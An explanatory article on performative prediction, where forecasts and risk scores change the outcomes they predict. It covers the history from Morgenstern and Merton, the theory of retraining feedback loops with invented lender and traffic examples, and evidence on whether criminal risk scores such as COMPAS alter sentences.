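# Predictions that change what they predict: feedback loops in algorithmic risk scores, recommendations and advice

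## What does it mean for a prediction to change what it predicts?

A performative prediction affects the outcome it predicts. A forecast of tomorrow's rain doesn't affect the rain, but forecasts about people often do affect the outcome, because someone reads the forecast, or a computer acts on it, before the outcome happens. Economists and sociologists have discussed this problem for about a century. Since 2020 it has also been a research field within machine learning, which builds models by fitting them to data.

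*Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives two everyday examples of predictions that change outcomes, one toward the prediction and one away from it. In the first, a video site uses a model to estimate how likely each visitor is to enjoy each video. The site displays videos with high estimates prominently, which itself makes a click more likely, so the forecast helps to produce the click. In the second, a navigation service forecasts light traffic on a certain road. Drivers see the forecast, switch to that road and fill it up, so the forecast helps to cause congestion.

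The video estimate is a self-fulfilling prediction because the way the site used it brought about the predicted outcome. The traffic forecast is self-defeating (some papers say "self-negating"), since its use prevents the outcome it predicted. Many performative predictions only make an outcome somewhat more or less likely, so they fit neither term.

### How engineers train, deploy and retrain a model

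A predictive model usually starts from a table of past cases. Each row holds some facts about a case, such as a viewer's history or a road's traffic at the same hour last week, and the outcome that followed. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions are as close as possible on average to the recorded outcomes. Engineers typically keep some rows out of training and use them to test the model. A firm or agency then deploys the model, which means running it on new cases whose outcomes are not yet known and acting on the results. Later, when new outcomes are available and the predictions have perhaps become less accurate, the engineers retrain the model on newer data.

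We can learn about the future from the check on held-back rows only if future cases arise in the same way as past ones. Standard theory assumes that they do. It treats old and new rows alike as draws from a fixed source of cases, called the data-generating distribution. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that this leaves no room for the model to alter the source. The assumption is convenient because engineers can compare a hundred candidate models on the same old records without deploying any of them. It is also true for many tasks, such as reading handwritten postcodes, where the program does not change what the sender wrote.

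It fails for the video site because the new data there shows only what visitors did with a page the model had arranged, not what the same visitors would have watched on a different page.

### From Morgenstern to machine learning

The economist Oskar Morgenstern raised this problem in a 1928 book on economic forecasting. Many of his contemporaries hoped that new statistical methods would let them predict the course of the economy, but Morgenstern thought the project was hopeless. He gave several arguments and contradicted himself in the process, according to Leonard (2010), in *Von Neumann, Morgenstern, and the Creation of Game Theory*. Some of his objections were about small and uneven samples. The argument that lasted was that consumers would react to a forecast and so make it false, whereas an astronomer's prediction doesn't move the stars. In a passage that Friedman (2014) quotes in *Fortune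 Tellers*, Morgenstern wrote that any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure". He compared the forecaster to Sherlock Holmes fleeing Professor Moriarty, with each man endlessly trying to anticipate what the other will anticipate.

This assumes that reactions push the outcome away from the forecast. Twenty years later, the American sociologist Robert Merton described reactions that push the outcome towards the forecast. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) coined the phrase and illustrated it with an invented bank. The Last National Bank is solvent until a rumour of insolvency leads depositors to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy begins as "a false definition of the situation" and provokes behaviour that makes it true. His main interest was racial prejudice. White trade unionists kept Black workers out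 of their unions on the ground that they broke strikes. With the unions and many other jobs closed to them, thousands of Black workers took jobs from employers whose staff were on strike, and the unionists took this as confirmation of their opinion. Biggs (2009) notes in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* that later writers rediscovered the idea under other names, including Karl Popper's "Oedipus effect".

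In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast can in principle influence events and still turn out right. If *p* is the published forecast, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and *R(p)* is the outcome after people react to it, the forecast is correct when *R(p) = p*. If *R* has no jumps, at least one correct forecast must exist, because an unbroken line from the left edge of a square to the right edge has to meet the diagonal, where *R(p) = p*.

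Suppose that when the navigation service publishes a forecast *p* of how full a road will be, the road fills to 0.8 − 0.6*p* of its capacity (the numbers are invented). If the forecast is 20%, the road ends up 68% full. If the forecast is 80%, so many drivers stay away that the road is only 32% full. But if the forecast is 50%, the road is exactly 50% full. So Morgenstern was wrong to think that a forecast can't be accurate if it influences the outcome.

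However, this kind of accuracy is a weaker achievement than it sounds. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proved that a forecaster with a reasonable amount of data and computing can always find predictions that match the outcomes they help to cause. The proof allows the forecaster to randomise, and it holds even when the response to predictions has jumps. Perdomo also constructs cases where such predictions agree perfectly with the observed odds yet explain none of the variation in outcomes.

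This older work made little impression on machine learning until Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) took it up in *Performative Prediction*. They kept most of the standard theory but let the source of the data depend on which model the firm has deployed. They observed that engineers who ignore this dependence see only that the new data differ from the old, and respond by retraining. Whether repeated retraining converges, and whether it converges on a good model, is a separate mathematical question. The word "performative" comes from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who used it for utterances that do something, such as promises.

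Researchers now apply the term widely. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, includes cases in which customers rearrange their finances to get a better credit score, which changes the model's inputs but may not change who repays. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) goes further, saying that performativity occurs whenever a model's prediction concerns people. That seems too broad, because a forecast about people doesn't change their behaviour if nobody sees or uses it.

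### Four elements, and the Oak School experiment

In *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, King and Mertens name four elements of a self-fulfilling prediction. Someone, or some automated process, must treat the prediction as credible. Someone must use it, by acting on it, passing it on or merely forming an expectation. That use must affect a system that is sensitive to it. Finally, the predicted outcome must come about because of that effect.

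Credibility in this sense doesn't have to rest on evidence. King and Mertens write that it can come from reputation, wishful thinking, the example of others, or the fact that a procedure requires a number and this one is available. They also drop Merton's requirement that the prediction be false at first.

A standard example is an experiment at an American elementary school, which Rosenthal and Jacobson (1968) called Oak School in *Pygmalion in the Classroom*. All the children took a nonverbal intelligence test, which the researchers told teachers could identify pupils about to "bloom" intellectually. They gave each teacher the names of the supposed bloomers in her class, but they had chosen these pupils, about a fifth of the school, at random. Eight months later, the children retook the test. The named pupils had gained just over twelve IQ points and the others just over eight. Chance alone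 would produce a difference at least this large about 2 times in 100. The advantage was greatest among the youngest children.

The case fits the four elements. The list was credible because it came from researchers and seemed to be based on a test. The teachers used it, at least by expecting more of certain children, and presumably through their manner, the work they set and the feedback they gave. Children are sensitive to such treatment, and the named pupils did gain more. But the evidence is uneven. The researchers controlled the list and measured the gains, while the account of what happened in the classroom was a hypothesis. Because the names were drawn at random, the list contained no information about the children, so the test cannot have spotted talent that the teachers had missed.

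Later researchers doubted that the effect was so large. A 1973 study, *Teachers' Expectations and Pupil Performance*, started from the failure of most attempts to replicate the result. Critics also faulted the test because some of the recorded scores fell outside the range of 60 to 160 that its norms covered. Raudenbush (1984), in *Magnitude of Teacher Expectancy Effects on Pupil IQ*, pooled 18 experiments to examine whether results varied so much because teachers did not always believe what researchers told them about a child. According to the research summary in Simply Psychology's *Pygmalion Effect*, the effects are largest when teachers receive the expectation before they have formed their own impression of the pupil. That would help explain why the youngest children at Oak School, whose teachers knew them least, gained most.

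Reviews have tended to attribute roughly 5 to 10% of the differences in pupils' achievement to teachers' expectations. In ordinary schools, those expectations also mostly reflect pupils' past performance, so they often come true for reasons other than the teachers' influence. The Oak School experiment is a good model of how to test for a self-fulfilling prediction, but a poor guide to how strong the effect usually is.

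### With the prediction and without it

The bloomers gained twelve points and the unnamed pupils gained eight, so the best estimate of the list's effect is the difference, about four points. A teacher who looked only at her bloomers would have seen the promised rise and might have credited the test with all twelve points.

The same comparison applies to any performative prediction. Each person or place has two possible outcomes, *Y₁* with the prediction in use and *Y₀* without it. The effect of the prediction is *Y₁ − Y₀*. Only one of the two outcomes happens, so nobody can observe the effect for a single case. Researchers instead compare groups, and the more alike the groups are, the more reliable the result. Assigning cases to groups at random makes the groups alike on average.

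Merton had already made this comparison in a footnote on the "suicidal prophecy", which diverts behaviour from "what would have been its course had the prophecy not been made". He also applied the comparison to the unions, noting that Black strikebreakers had virtually disappeared from industries where the unions admitted Black workers. This evidence is suggestive but weaker than that from Oak School, because those industries may have differed in other ways from the ones where unions still excluded Black workers.

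Accuracy can't replace this comparison, because it compares the prediction only with *Y₁*, not with *Y₀*. Suppose an alarm in an intensive care unit warns that a patient will collapse. Nurses respond, the patient recovers, and the warning is logged as a false alarm. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) suggests interpreting such warnings as forecasts of *Y₀*, meaning the risk if the system had not been deployed, in which case the alarm may have been correct.

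The effect of a new model's prediction also depends on what it is compared with, which could be no prediction, an older model's prediction or a professional's hunch. The effect may be large against one of these and negligible against another.

The comparison misses cases where a prediction causes an outcome that would have happened anyway. Suppose a teacher is told that a pupil will succeed, so she gives the pupil harder exercises, and the pupil succeeds because of them. King and Mertens call the prediction transformative if the pupil would otherwise have failed. They call it operative if the pupil would have found some other source of motivation and succeeded anyway. They compare an operative prediction to a careless bonfire that sets a forest alight shortly before lightning would have done so. They distinguish both kinds from a prediction that merely secures its outcome, as when a teacher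 is disposed to mark a promising pupil generously, but the pupil's work is so good that the teacher never needs to be generous.

*Y₁* and *Y₀* differ only when the prediction is transformative. That difference is probably what matters most to someone deciding whether to keep a scoring system. Someone asking who brought about a particular result also has reason to care about operative predictions.

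### Effects on behaviour and effects on measurement

A prediction can also come true because it changes what gets recorded about people, even if it doesn't change what they do. In another of King and Mertens's examples, a teacher who expects a pupil to do well doesn't change her teaching but reads the pupil's essay more charitably. The pupil gets a higher mark for the same essay she would have written anyway. This is an effect on measurement rather than on behaviour.

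How much a prediction can affect the measurement of its outcome depends on how the prediction is worded and who scores the outcome. A teacher has a good deal of discretion in judging "She will do well in essays", but almost none in judging "She will answer at least forty of fifty multiple-choice questions correctly".

Comparing recorded outcomes with and without a prediction does not separate its effect on what happens from its effect on what gets recorded. Random assignment would show that named pupils get better marks, but not whether they had learned more. Finding that out requires a marker who does not know which pupils were on the list. The two effects can even run in opposite directions. Extra police patrols might deter some offences but still raise the number that officers record.

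### When influence becomes a loop

In a feedback loop, the outcome that a prediction influenced then affects later predictions, or the trust that people place in them. The examples so far don't include that step. At Oak School the researchers drew up one list and did not use the retest results to make another, and Merton's bank failed only once.

King and Mertens distinguish two ways this can happen, which an invented sequel to Oak School illustrates. Suppose the teachers notice that the children listed as bloomers did improve. Next year they take the new list more seriously and act on it more firmly, although the researchers still draw it at random. This is a credibility feedback loop, in which users trust a predictor more because the outcomes it influenced matched its predictions, while the predictions themselves stay the same. Now suppose the school trains a model on last year's results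 to pick this year's bloomers. If the random list happened to include many children with older siblings, having an older sibling will look like a sign of promise, and the model will pick more such children. This is an outcome feedback loop, in which outcomes influenced by earlier predictions become data for new ones. The content of the predictions changes, and a chance feature of the first list becomes a pattern in later ones.

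Self-defeating predictions can also create feedback loops. If the navigation service records the jam it caused and forecasts heavy traffic for the next day, drivers may avoid the road. The service will then record a clear road and send drivers back. Users can see these errors, but when a prediction comes true, they have no reason to look for a mistake.

The data that come back may also not represent everyone the predictions are meant to cover. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) consider an app whose owner uses data from existing users to draw conclusions about all potential users. Both groups may react to the app's predictions. In the worst case they analyse, existing users fulfil the predictions while the wider population does the opposite. The predictions then look accurate in the owner's records, even though those records are a poor guide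 to the wider population.

A claim that a predictive system creates a feedback loop therefore needs evidence that its predictions affect outcomes and that those outcomes affect later predictions or users' trust. The Oak School experiment tested only whether predictions affect outcomes. Proof that a video site retrains on its own click records would establish only that outcomes affect later predictions, not how much the site's recommendations had changed what people clicked.

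## What happens when a model is retrained on outcomes it has influenced?

Retraining a model on outcomes it has influenced creates an outcome feedback loop. If people react only weakly to predictions, repeated retraining tends to settle on one model, whose predictions fit the data that results from using it. But a different model might have made smaller errors or led to better outcomes for the people it scores.

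### Correct public forecasts

The theory began with the simpler case of a single published number and no retraining. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, asked whether a price forecast could still come true after suppliers had reacted to it. Simon asked the same about election forecasts, which may draw voters to the leading candidate or to the underdog. They found that some forecast *p* equals the outcome *R(p)* that follows it, as long as the response *R* has no jumps.

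The theorem doesn't identify the number the forecaster should publish. To find it, they would need to know *R*, which includes how far people will believe the forecast, as *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) points out. The result is also less general than it looks. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) studied an economy with uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

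In 1963 Roger Buck, writing in *Philosophy of Science*, read Grunberg and Modigliani's theorem as a claim about repeated correction. The forecaster publishes a number, sees how people react, and publishes a corrected number, until eventually the forecast matches what people do. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, replied that he had misunderstood their theorem, which concerned only whether a correct forecast exists. But Buck's procedure is close to what engineers do when they retrain a model, so the conditions under which it works still matter.

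### Two invented lenders

Consider an invented mortgage lender that charges a higher interest rate when it predicts a higher risk. Larger payments make default more likely, so the chance of default is 0.10 + 0.5*p*, where *p* is the predicted risk. To keep the arithmetic simple, all borrowers are alike and get the same prediction. (How large such effects are in real lending is an empirical question.)

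Before the lender used a model, everyone paid the lowest rate and 10% of borrowers defaulted. The first model therefore predicts 10%. The lender raises its rates to match, and 15% default. The engineers conclude that the model underestimated the risk, and they retrain it on the new records. The table shows the process.

| Predicted risk | Default rate that follows | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
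| 10% | 15% | 0.130 |
| 15% | 17.5% | 0.145 |
| 17.5% | 18.75% | 0.1525 |
| 20% (the limit) | 20% | 0.160 |

Each retraining halves the gap between the forecast and 20%. At 20%, the forecast is accurate and an auditor would find nothing wrong with it. Yet only 10% would have defaulted if the model had predicted zero, so using the model causes half of the defaults.

The last column gives the average squared difference between the prediction and each borrower's outcome, counting a default as 1 and a repayment as 0. When the model predicts 20%, a fifth of borrowers default and contribute 0.8² = 0.64 each, while the rest contribute 0.2² = 0.04 each, so the average is 0.16. When it predicts zero, a tenth default and contribute 1 each, and the rest contribute nothing, so the average is 0.10. The prediction of zero is too low, but its average squared error is smaller than the accurate prediction's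 because it leaves the lender with borrowers who are easier to predict.

However, engineers who retrain will not keep predicting zero. On records where 10% of borrowers defaulted, a prediction of 10% has an error of 0.09, which looks better than the 0.10 from predicting zero. Once they deploy the 10% prediction, the default rate rises and its error becomes 0.13.

In a hypothetical example, a payday lender's borrowers default with probability 0.30 + 0.7*p*, where *p* is the model's predicted probability of default. Repeated retraining raises the prediction from 30% to 51%, then to 66% and 76%, and on towards 100%. The expected squared error falls from 0.29 to 0.25 to 0.19, and reaches zero when the model predicts certain default and thereby causes it. The model is then perfect by the usual measure, although 70% of the borrowers would have repaid if it had predicted zero. A real lender would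 stop lending long before that point, and would then have no new outcomes to record.

### Forecasts that overshoot

When a prediction is self-defeating, retraining can make the forecasts alternate between too low and too high. The earlier road fills to 0.8 − 0.6*p* of its capacity when the navigation service forecasts *p*. If the service starts at 20% and then forecasts whatever it measured the day before, its first five forecasts are 20%, 68%, 39%, 56% and 46%, and they continue to approach the correct value of 50%.

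If drivers react more strongly, the swings need not shrink. If the road fills to 1 − *p*, for example, the forecasts alternate between 20% and 80% for ever, each wrong by 60 percentage points. The 1954 theorem guarantees that a correct forecast exists, and here it is 50%, but repeated correction never reaches it. Palacio-Vera describes a similar result about farm prices that the economist Rothschild published in 1964. With perfect public forecasts, the price settled after a series of shrinking swings, but with imperfect ones it never reached equilibrium.

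One remedy is to include data from earlier deployments when retraining. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) shows, in theory and in experiments, that this improves convergence. In the road example, a service that averages all its past measurements records 80% on the first day and 20% on the second. It therefore forecasts 50% on the third day, and its forecasts are correct from then on.

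### Stable points and performative optima

Machine-learning models have many parameters and give different people different predictions, so Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues replaced the curve *R* with a distribution map, *D(θ)*. For each setting *θ* of the model's parameters, *D(θ)* is the distribution of cases that results from deploying the model with that setting. A case includes the model's inputs and the outcome, and deployment may change either. For the mortgage lender, *θ* is just the predicted risk, and *D(θ)* is a population in which a share 0.10 + 0.5*θ* of borrowers default.

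Engineers choose a loss function, *ℓ(z; θ)*, which measures how badly model *θ* does on case *z*. Squared error is one example. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

*PR(θ)* = average of *ℓ(z; θ)* over cases *z* drawn from *D(θ)*.

A performative optimum is a model with the lowest possible performative risk. A model *θ* is a stable point if no other model *θ′* has a lower average loss on *D(θ)*, the data that deploying *θ* produces. Engineers who retrain on those data therefore get the same model back. This definition compares both models on the same data, even though deploying *θ′* would have produced different data.

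The mortgage lender's stable point is 20% and its performative optimum is 0%. For the payday lender, both are 100%. In general, neither stability nor optimality implies the other.

Stability is much easier to check than optimality. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain, engineers can collect data under current conditions, fit the best model they can, and see whether it beats the one in use. To check for optimality, they would have to know how every other model would perform after deployment, which they generally can't learn from current data. This may be one reason early research concentrated on stable points.

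### When retraining converges

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point, from any starting model, under three assumptions.

The first limits how strongly the population reacts. If two models' parameters differ by a distance *d*, the data they produce may differ by at most *εd*, where *ε* is called the sensitivity. The difference between two sets of data is their "earth mover's" distance, which is the average distance one would have to move the cases in one set to turn it into the other. If *ε* = 0, the model has no influence and the theory reduces to ordinary machine learning.

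The second assumption is that the loss is smooth, meaning that when a case changes by one unit, the slope of the loss with respect to the parameters changes by at most *β*. This limits how much a small change in the data can affect training.

The third is that the loss is strongly convex, with curvature of at least *γ*. A graph of the loss against the parameters is then shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. If the bottom were nearly flat, a small change in the data could move that point a long way and produce a very different model.

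Retraining converges if *ε* < *γ/β*. Suppose the current model is a distance *d* from the stable point. Its data then differ from the data at the stable point by at most *εd*. This difference changes the slope of the loss by at most *βεd*, which moves the minimum of a loss with curvature *γ* by at most *βεd/γ*. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most *εβ/γ*. This factor is below 1 when *ε* < *γ/β*, so the distance shrinks towards zero.

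The invented examples fit this result. For squared error, *β* and *γ* both equal 2, so the threshold *γ/β* is 1. The mortgage lender has a sensitivity of 0.5, so each retraining halves the distance to 20%. The payday lender has a sensitivity of 0.7, so each retraining shrinks the distance from certain default by 30%. The first road has a sensitivity of 0.6. The road that fills to 1 − *p* has a sensitivity of 1, which just fails the condition.

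If any of the three assumptions does not hold, retraining may fail to converge. The theorem also does not establish whether the stable point is a good one. Both lenders comfortably satisfy its conditions.

In practice, engineers work from limited samples and often adjust a model gradually instead of refitting it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that such methods also converge, though more slowly, when *ε* < *γ/β* and the loss meets some further conditions. Engineers must also decide how often to deploy. Releasing every small update takes fewer samples in total than collecting more data between releases, but it takes more releases, and each one changes the data again. Frequent releases work well when people react weakly to the model, but waiting works better when they react strongly.

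### How bad a stable point can be

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues also proved that every stable point lies within a certain distance of every performative optimum, which suggests that retraining produces a nearly optimal model when the sensitivity is small. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that this bound can be too loose to be useful, with examples in which retraining converges to the model with the highest performative risk. This can happen when *ε* lies between *γ/(2β)* and *γ/β*, where the retraining theorem still applies.

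Below half the retraining threshold, *γ/(2β)*, and under a further condition on how data from different models combine, the performative risk is bowl-shaped. A firm could then find the best model by making small changes and keeping those that reduce the error. Above *γ/(2β)*, the risk may not be bowl-shaped. The mortgage lender is exactly at *γ/(2β)*, and its performative risk is a straight line, 0.10 + 0.3*p*. The payday lender is above it, and its performative risk, 0.30 + 0.1*p* − 0.4*p*², is a hill with its top at 12.5%. If the payday lender began with a prediction below 12.5% and experimented with small changes, it would end up predicting zero, and 30% of its borrowers would default. If it began above 12.5%, it would end up predicting certain default, and all of its borrowers would default.

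Miller and colleagues compare a stable point to an echo chamber, where people hear their own opinions repeated and take this as confirmation. In one of their examples, the average outcome always equals the model's prediction. Every model is then stable, and engineers can't use the data to choose between them, even though some have much larger errors than others.

They propose modeling people's reactions explicitly. The firm first deploys deliberately varied models to estimate how the data change in response, then uses this estimate to choose the model with the lowest performative risk. In a simulation of credit scoring, this method needed only a few thousand samples, while a method that used only trial and error had not fully converged after a million. But the simulated response took a simple form that the method assumed. A real bank would have to try varied models on actual applicants, and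 estimating their reactions from existing records is harder.

### Learning and steering

Suppose a firm currently uses model *φ* and is considering model *θ*. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the performative risk of the new model into two parts:

*PR(θ)* = [loss of *θ* on the current data, *D(φ)*] + [change in the loss of *θ* when the data move from *D(φ)* to *D(θ)*].

A firm can reduce the first part by finding a model that fits the population as it is (learning), and the second by changing the population so that the model fits it better (steering).

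For example, suppose the mortgage lender is at its stable point of 20%, with an error of 0.16, and switches to a prediction of zero. On the current records, where 20% of borrowers defaulted, the new prediction has an error of 0.20, so it is worse in terms of learning. Steering accounts for all of the improvement, because deploying the new prediction lowers the default rate to 10% and the error to 0.10.

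The same is true if the payday lender raises its prediction from 30% to 100%. Its error on the current records rises from 0.29 to 0.49. Deployment then makes everyone default, and the error falls to zero.

The mortgage lender steered its borrowers away from default and the payday lender steered them into it, but the formula treats the two alike because its loss function measures only accuracy. So steering isn't bad in itself, and low error doesn't show whether it did any good. Engineers could choose a loss function that also counts the harm of a default, or only that harm, in which case both lenders would announce a default risk of zero. Mathematics can't determine which to use, because that depends on what the system is for.

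Ordinary retraining minimises only the first part of the formula. It still steers outcomes, since both lenders' default rates moved every time they deployed a new model, but nobody chose the direction. A firm that does choose the direction may have different interests from its users, and how far it can move those users depends on its performative power.

Steering also makes learning harder. Rodemann and colleagues find that the more a model's predictions alter the people it samples or the wider population, the weaker the guarantee that what it learned from the sample will hold for everyone else. But they also find that retraining on samples the model has already distorted can improve these guarantees.

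### Calibrated predictions that aren't useful

The 1954 theorem and the retraining theorem both assume that people's responses don't jump suddenly when a prediction changes slightly. But such jumps are common because institutions often act on cutoffs. A school, for instance, may give extra help to every student whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a certain level. A tiny change in the prediction can then decide whether a student gets it.

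Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, use a simple case to show what can go wrong. In an invented school version of their example, every student whose predicted chance of graduating is one half or less gets help and graduates, and every student with a higher predicted chance gets no help and drops out, so no forecast comes true. If the school predicts 0, everyone graduates, so it retrains and predicts 1, and then everyone drops out. The predictions keep alternating between 0 and 1 and are as wrong as possible each time.

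Perdomo's randomised forecasts avoid this problem, and he proved that they can always be found. They are calibrated, meaning that events with a forecast of 20% happen 20% of the time, both overall and within many kinds of subgroup. His proof assumes that predictions affect only outcomes, not the model's inputs.

The method borrows from algorithms that make forecasts one at a time. Before each forecast, such an algorithm uses its past errors in similar cases to choose a number at which those errors roughly cancel out. Mathematicians had already proved that this works even against an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome, and a population that reacts to forecasts can't be harder to handle than that opponent. After many rounds, the forecaster keeps all the forecasting rules the algorithm used and picks one at random for each new case. The calibration error shrinks roughly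 in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds, about as fast as it would if predictions had no influence.

In Perdomo's example of calibrated but useless forecasts, an event has probability *p* + 0.01 if the forecast *p* is at most one half, and *p* − 0.01 if *p* is higher. A forecaster who randomly alternates between one half and a number very slightly above it is calibrated, because the event happens about half the time. The squared error is about 0.25, the worst any forecast could produce here. Always predicting 0 would make the event happen 1% of the time, with an error of 0.01, and always predicting 1 would do equally well.

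A statistician who tested the calibrated forecasts against the data would find no sign that they had influenced the outcomes. They would look like sound forecasts of an event that is as unpredictable as a coin toss, but the forecasts themselves made it unpredictable. Perdomo proved that, for yes-or-no outcomes and squared error, forecasts that are calibrated in this strong sense are also stable, so they have the same weakness as other stable points.

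Farina and Perdomo extended the result to predictions that change people's characteristics as well as their outcomes. Their result covers "no-regret" training methods, which over time do about as well on average as the best single model would have done on the same data. If a firm saves the models that such a method produces and then uses one of them at random, the mixture is approximately stable, however people respond. Retraining on all past data, instead of only the latest, is often a no-regret method. At the invented school, it gives predictions of 0, 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2 and 3/5, and later predictions approach one half.

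A single stable model may not exist, so randomising among models is necessary in general. Even where a stable model does exist, finding it can be as hard as computing equilibria in games, for which nobody knows an efficient general method. But a bank that randomised among models might give identical applicants different scores, which could be difficult to justify to them.

### What the framework leaves out

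In the basic distribution map, a given model always produces the same data, whatever the firm deployed before it. But a borrower who defaulted under the old model still has the default on record when the firm deploys a new one. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (2020) accounts for this by letting the new data depend on the previous data as well as on the model. It also notes that some groups learn about a new model sooner than others, so the data may keep changing for some time even if the model stays the same.

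The basic framework assumes that the population has finished reacting to a model, but doesn't specify how long this takes. Suppose that the mortgage lender switches from 20% to zero, but the default rate moves only half the remaining distance to its new level of 10% each year. It will be 15% after one year, 12.5% after two and about 11% after three, so a one-year trial would show only half of the eventual benefit. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* notes that traffic may settle within hours of a new recommendation, whereas loan applicants may take years to adapt.

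The survey also reports no known study that has measured a distribution map in the real world. Researchers instead run experiments on invented data, or take a real dataset and add an assumed reaction to it. The theorems show what can happen at a given strength of reaction, but they don't establish how strong reactions usually are, so it is hard to say whether any actual bank or school meets the condition *ε* < *γ/β*.

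Finally, the distribution map describes which data follow from which model, but not why. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner see this simplicity as a strength, because the same theorems then cover loans, traffic and videos. But someone who wants to fix a particular system needs to know the mechanism. If defaults rise because the lender charges higher interest when predicted risk is higher, the lender could forecast the default rate at each interest rate and consider those forecasts when setting rates. If the model has become less accurate because applicants have learned which facts improve their scores and rearranged their finances, forecasts for each interest rate won't solve the problem.

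## Can a risk score cause the reoffending it predicts?

Courts and prisons use statistical risk assessment tools to score how likely a person is to reoffend or miss a court date. If a high score leads a judge to imprison someone, and prison makes that person more likely to offend after release, the score has helped cause the crime it predicted. There is good evidence that scores change some judges' decisions, but much less evidence that prison raises later offending on average. The studies that come closest to testing the whole chain have not found that high scores lead to more crime.

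In *Making a Murderer* (2023), Khosrowi and van Basshuysen set out the argument with an invented defendant, Terrell. He is 18 and has no criminal record when police arrest him for possessing methamphetamine with intent to distribute. A risk assessment tool rates him as high risk, so the judge rules out probation and sentences him to five years in prison. There, a cellmate extorts money from him, and he joins a gang for protection. Within six months of his release, he shoots and kills a man said to owe the gang money. If the judge had put him on probation, he would not have met the cellmate or joined the gang. Yet anyone checking the tool's accuracy would count his high-risk rating as correct, because he reoffended.

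Khosrowi and van Basshuysen argue that a high score makes the sentence harsher, and that the harsher sentence makes later offending more likely. They cite research on each step but call the argument a "proof-of-concept" and do not claim to have found a real case like Terrell's. They also note that a judge's own hunch could have the same effect.

### Do scores change sentences?

The best-known case is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors accused Loomis of being the driver in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the trial court received a report that included his scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that later became the subject of a dispute about racial bias. COMPAS rated him high risk on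 all three of its scales, which cover pretrial, general and violent reoffending.

The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The prosecutor cited them anyway as factors in choosing the sentence. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". In ruling out probation, he cited the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history (including on supervision) and the risk assessment. Loomis received six years of confinement and five of supervision.

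When Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, the judge refused. He said he had used COMPAS only to corroborate his other findings, and that without it the sentence "would have been exactly the same". The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the decision. It ruled that judges may consider COMPAS scores but may not use them to decide whether or how long to imprison someone, and must give independent reasons for the sentence. The chief justice wrote separately to stress that judges may "consider" a score but not "rely" on it.

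Khosrowi and van Basshuysen reply that the judge made the wrong comparison. He compared a high score with no score, but to find out whether the score contributed to the sentence, we need to know what he would have done if it had been low. A judge might choose prison if the score is high or missing, and probation if it is low. Such a judge could truthfully say of any high-scoring defendant that the sentence would have been the same without the score, even though the sentence depended on the score.

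The judge's comparison matters instead for whether Wisconsin should use COMPAS at all. If his answer was accurate, Loomis was no worse off than he would have been in a court without the tool. But the judge was defending his own sentence after imposing it, and nobody can check what he would have done without it. The case also contains no evidence for the second link, because the opinion covers Loomis's sentence, not what he did afterwards.

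Rules about how officials should use a score may not limit its influence. In Catalonia, prison staff can lower a score from the risk assessment tool RisCanvi if they justify the change. But *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) cites reports that prosecutors have continued to quote the original high score when arguing against parole.

The best evidence on how often scores change sentences comes from Virginia. In July 2002 its courts began scoring people convicted of drug, theft and fraud offences who had no violent convictions and for whom the sentencing guidelines recommended jail or prison. Anyone who scored below a cutoff was recommended for an alternative punishment, such as probation, though judges could ignore the recommendation. Officials had originally set the cutoff to pick out the lowest-risk quarter of defendants.

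Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared people who scored just above the cutoff with people who scored just below it. People a point or two apart on the scale differ little, so the two groups should be alike except for the ticked box. They found no sudden change at the cutoff in age, race, sex, recent convictions or the sentence the guidelines recommended. But people just above the cutoff were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% longer. Their *Online Appendix* (2023) to the later journal version puts the difference in sentence length at 1.75 months, when the average sentence was just under 11 months.

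So the first link held in Virginia, at least for a while, though judges followed the recommendation for only 44% of the people who received it. The difference at the cutoff was largest in the first two years, and in most later periods it was too small to distinguish from zero.

The tool mostly redistributed punishment. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that sentences became about 10% longer for the fifth of defendants with the highest predicted scores and about 7% shorter for the fifth with the lowest, while the overall imprisonment rate stayed the same. Bahl, Topaz and colleagues, in *Algorithms in Judges' Hands*, found a similar pattern in Broward County, Florida, by comparing sentences before and after its courts adopted COMPAS. Judges became much more likely to confine people with high scores and much less likely to confine people with low ones, and confinement fell overall. This is weaker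 evidence than the comparison at Virginia's cutoff, because other things in the county may have changed at the same time.

The recommendations from Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders could only lengthen sentences, and people just above its first cutoff did get longer ones. Yet sentences for rape fell by about a quarter after the state adopted the tool. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that low scores made judges more lenient by protecting them from political blame, since they could point to the score if the person later committed another crime.

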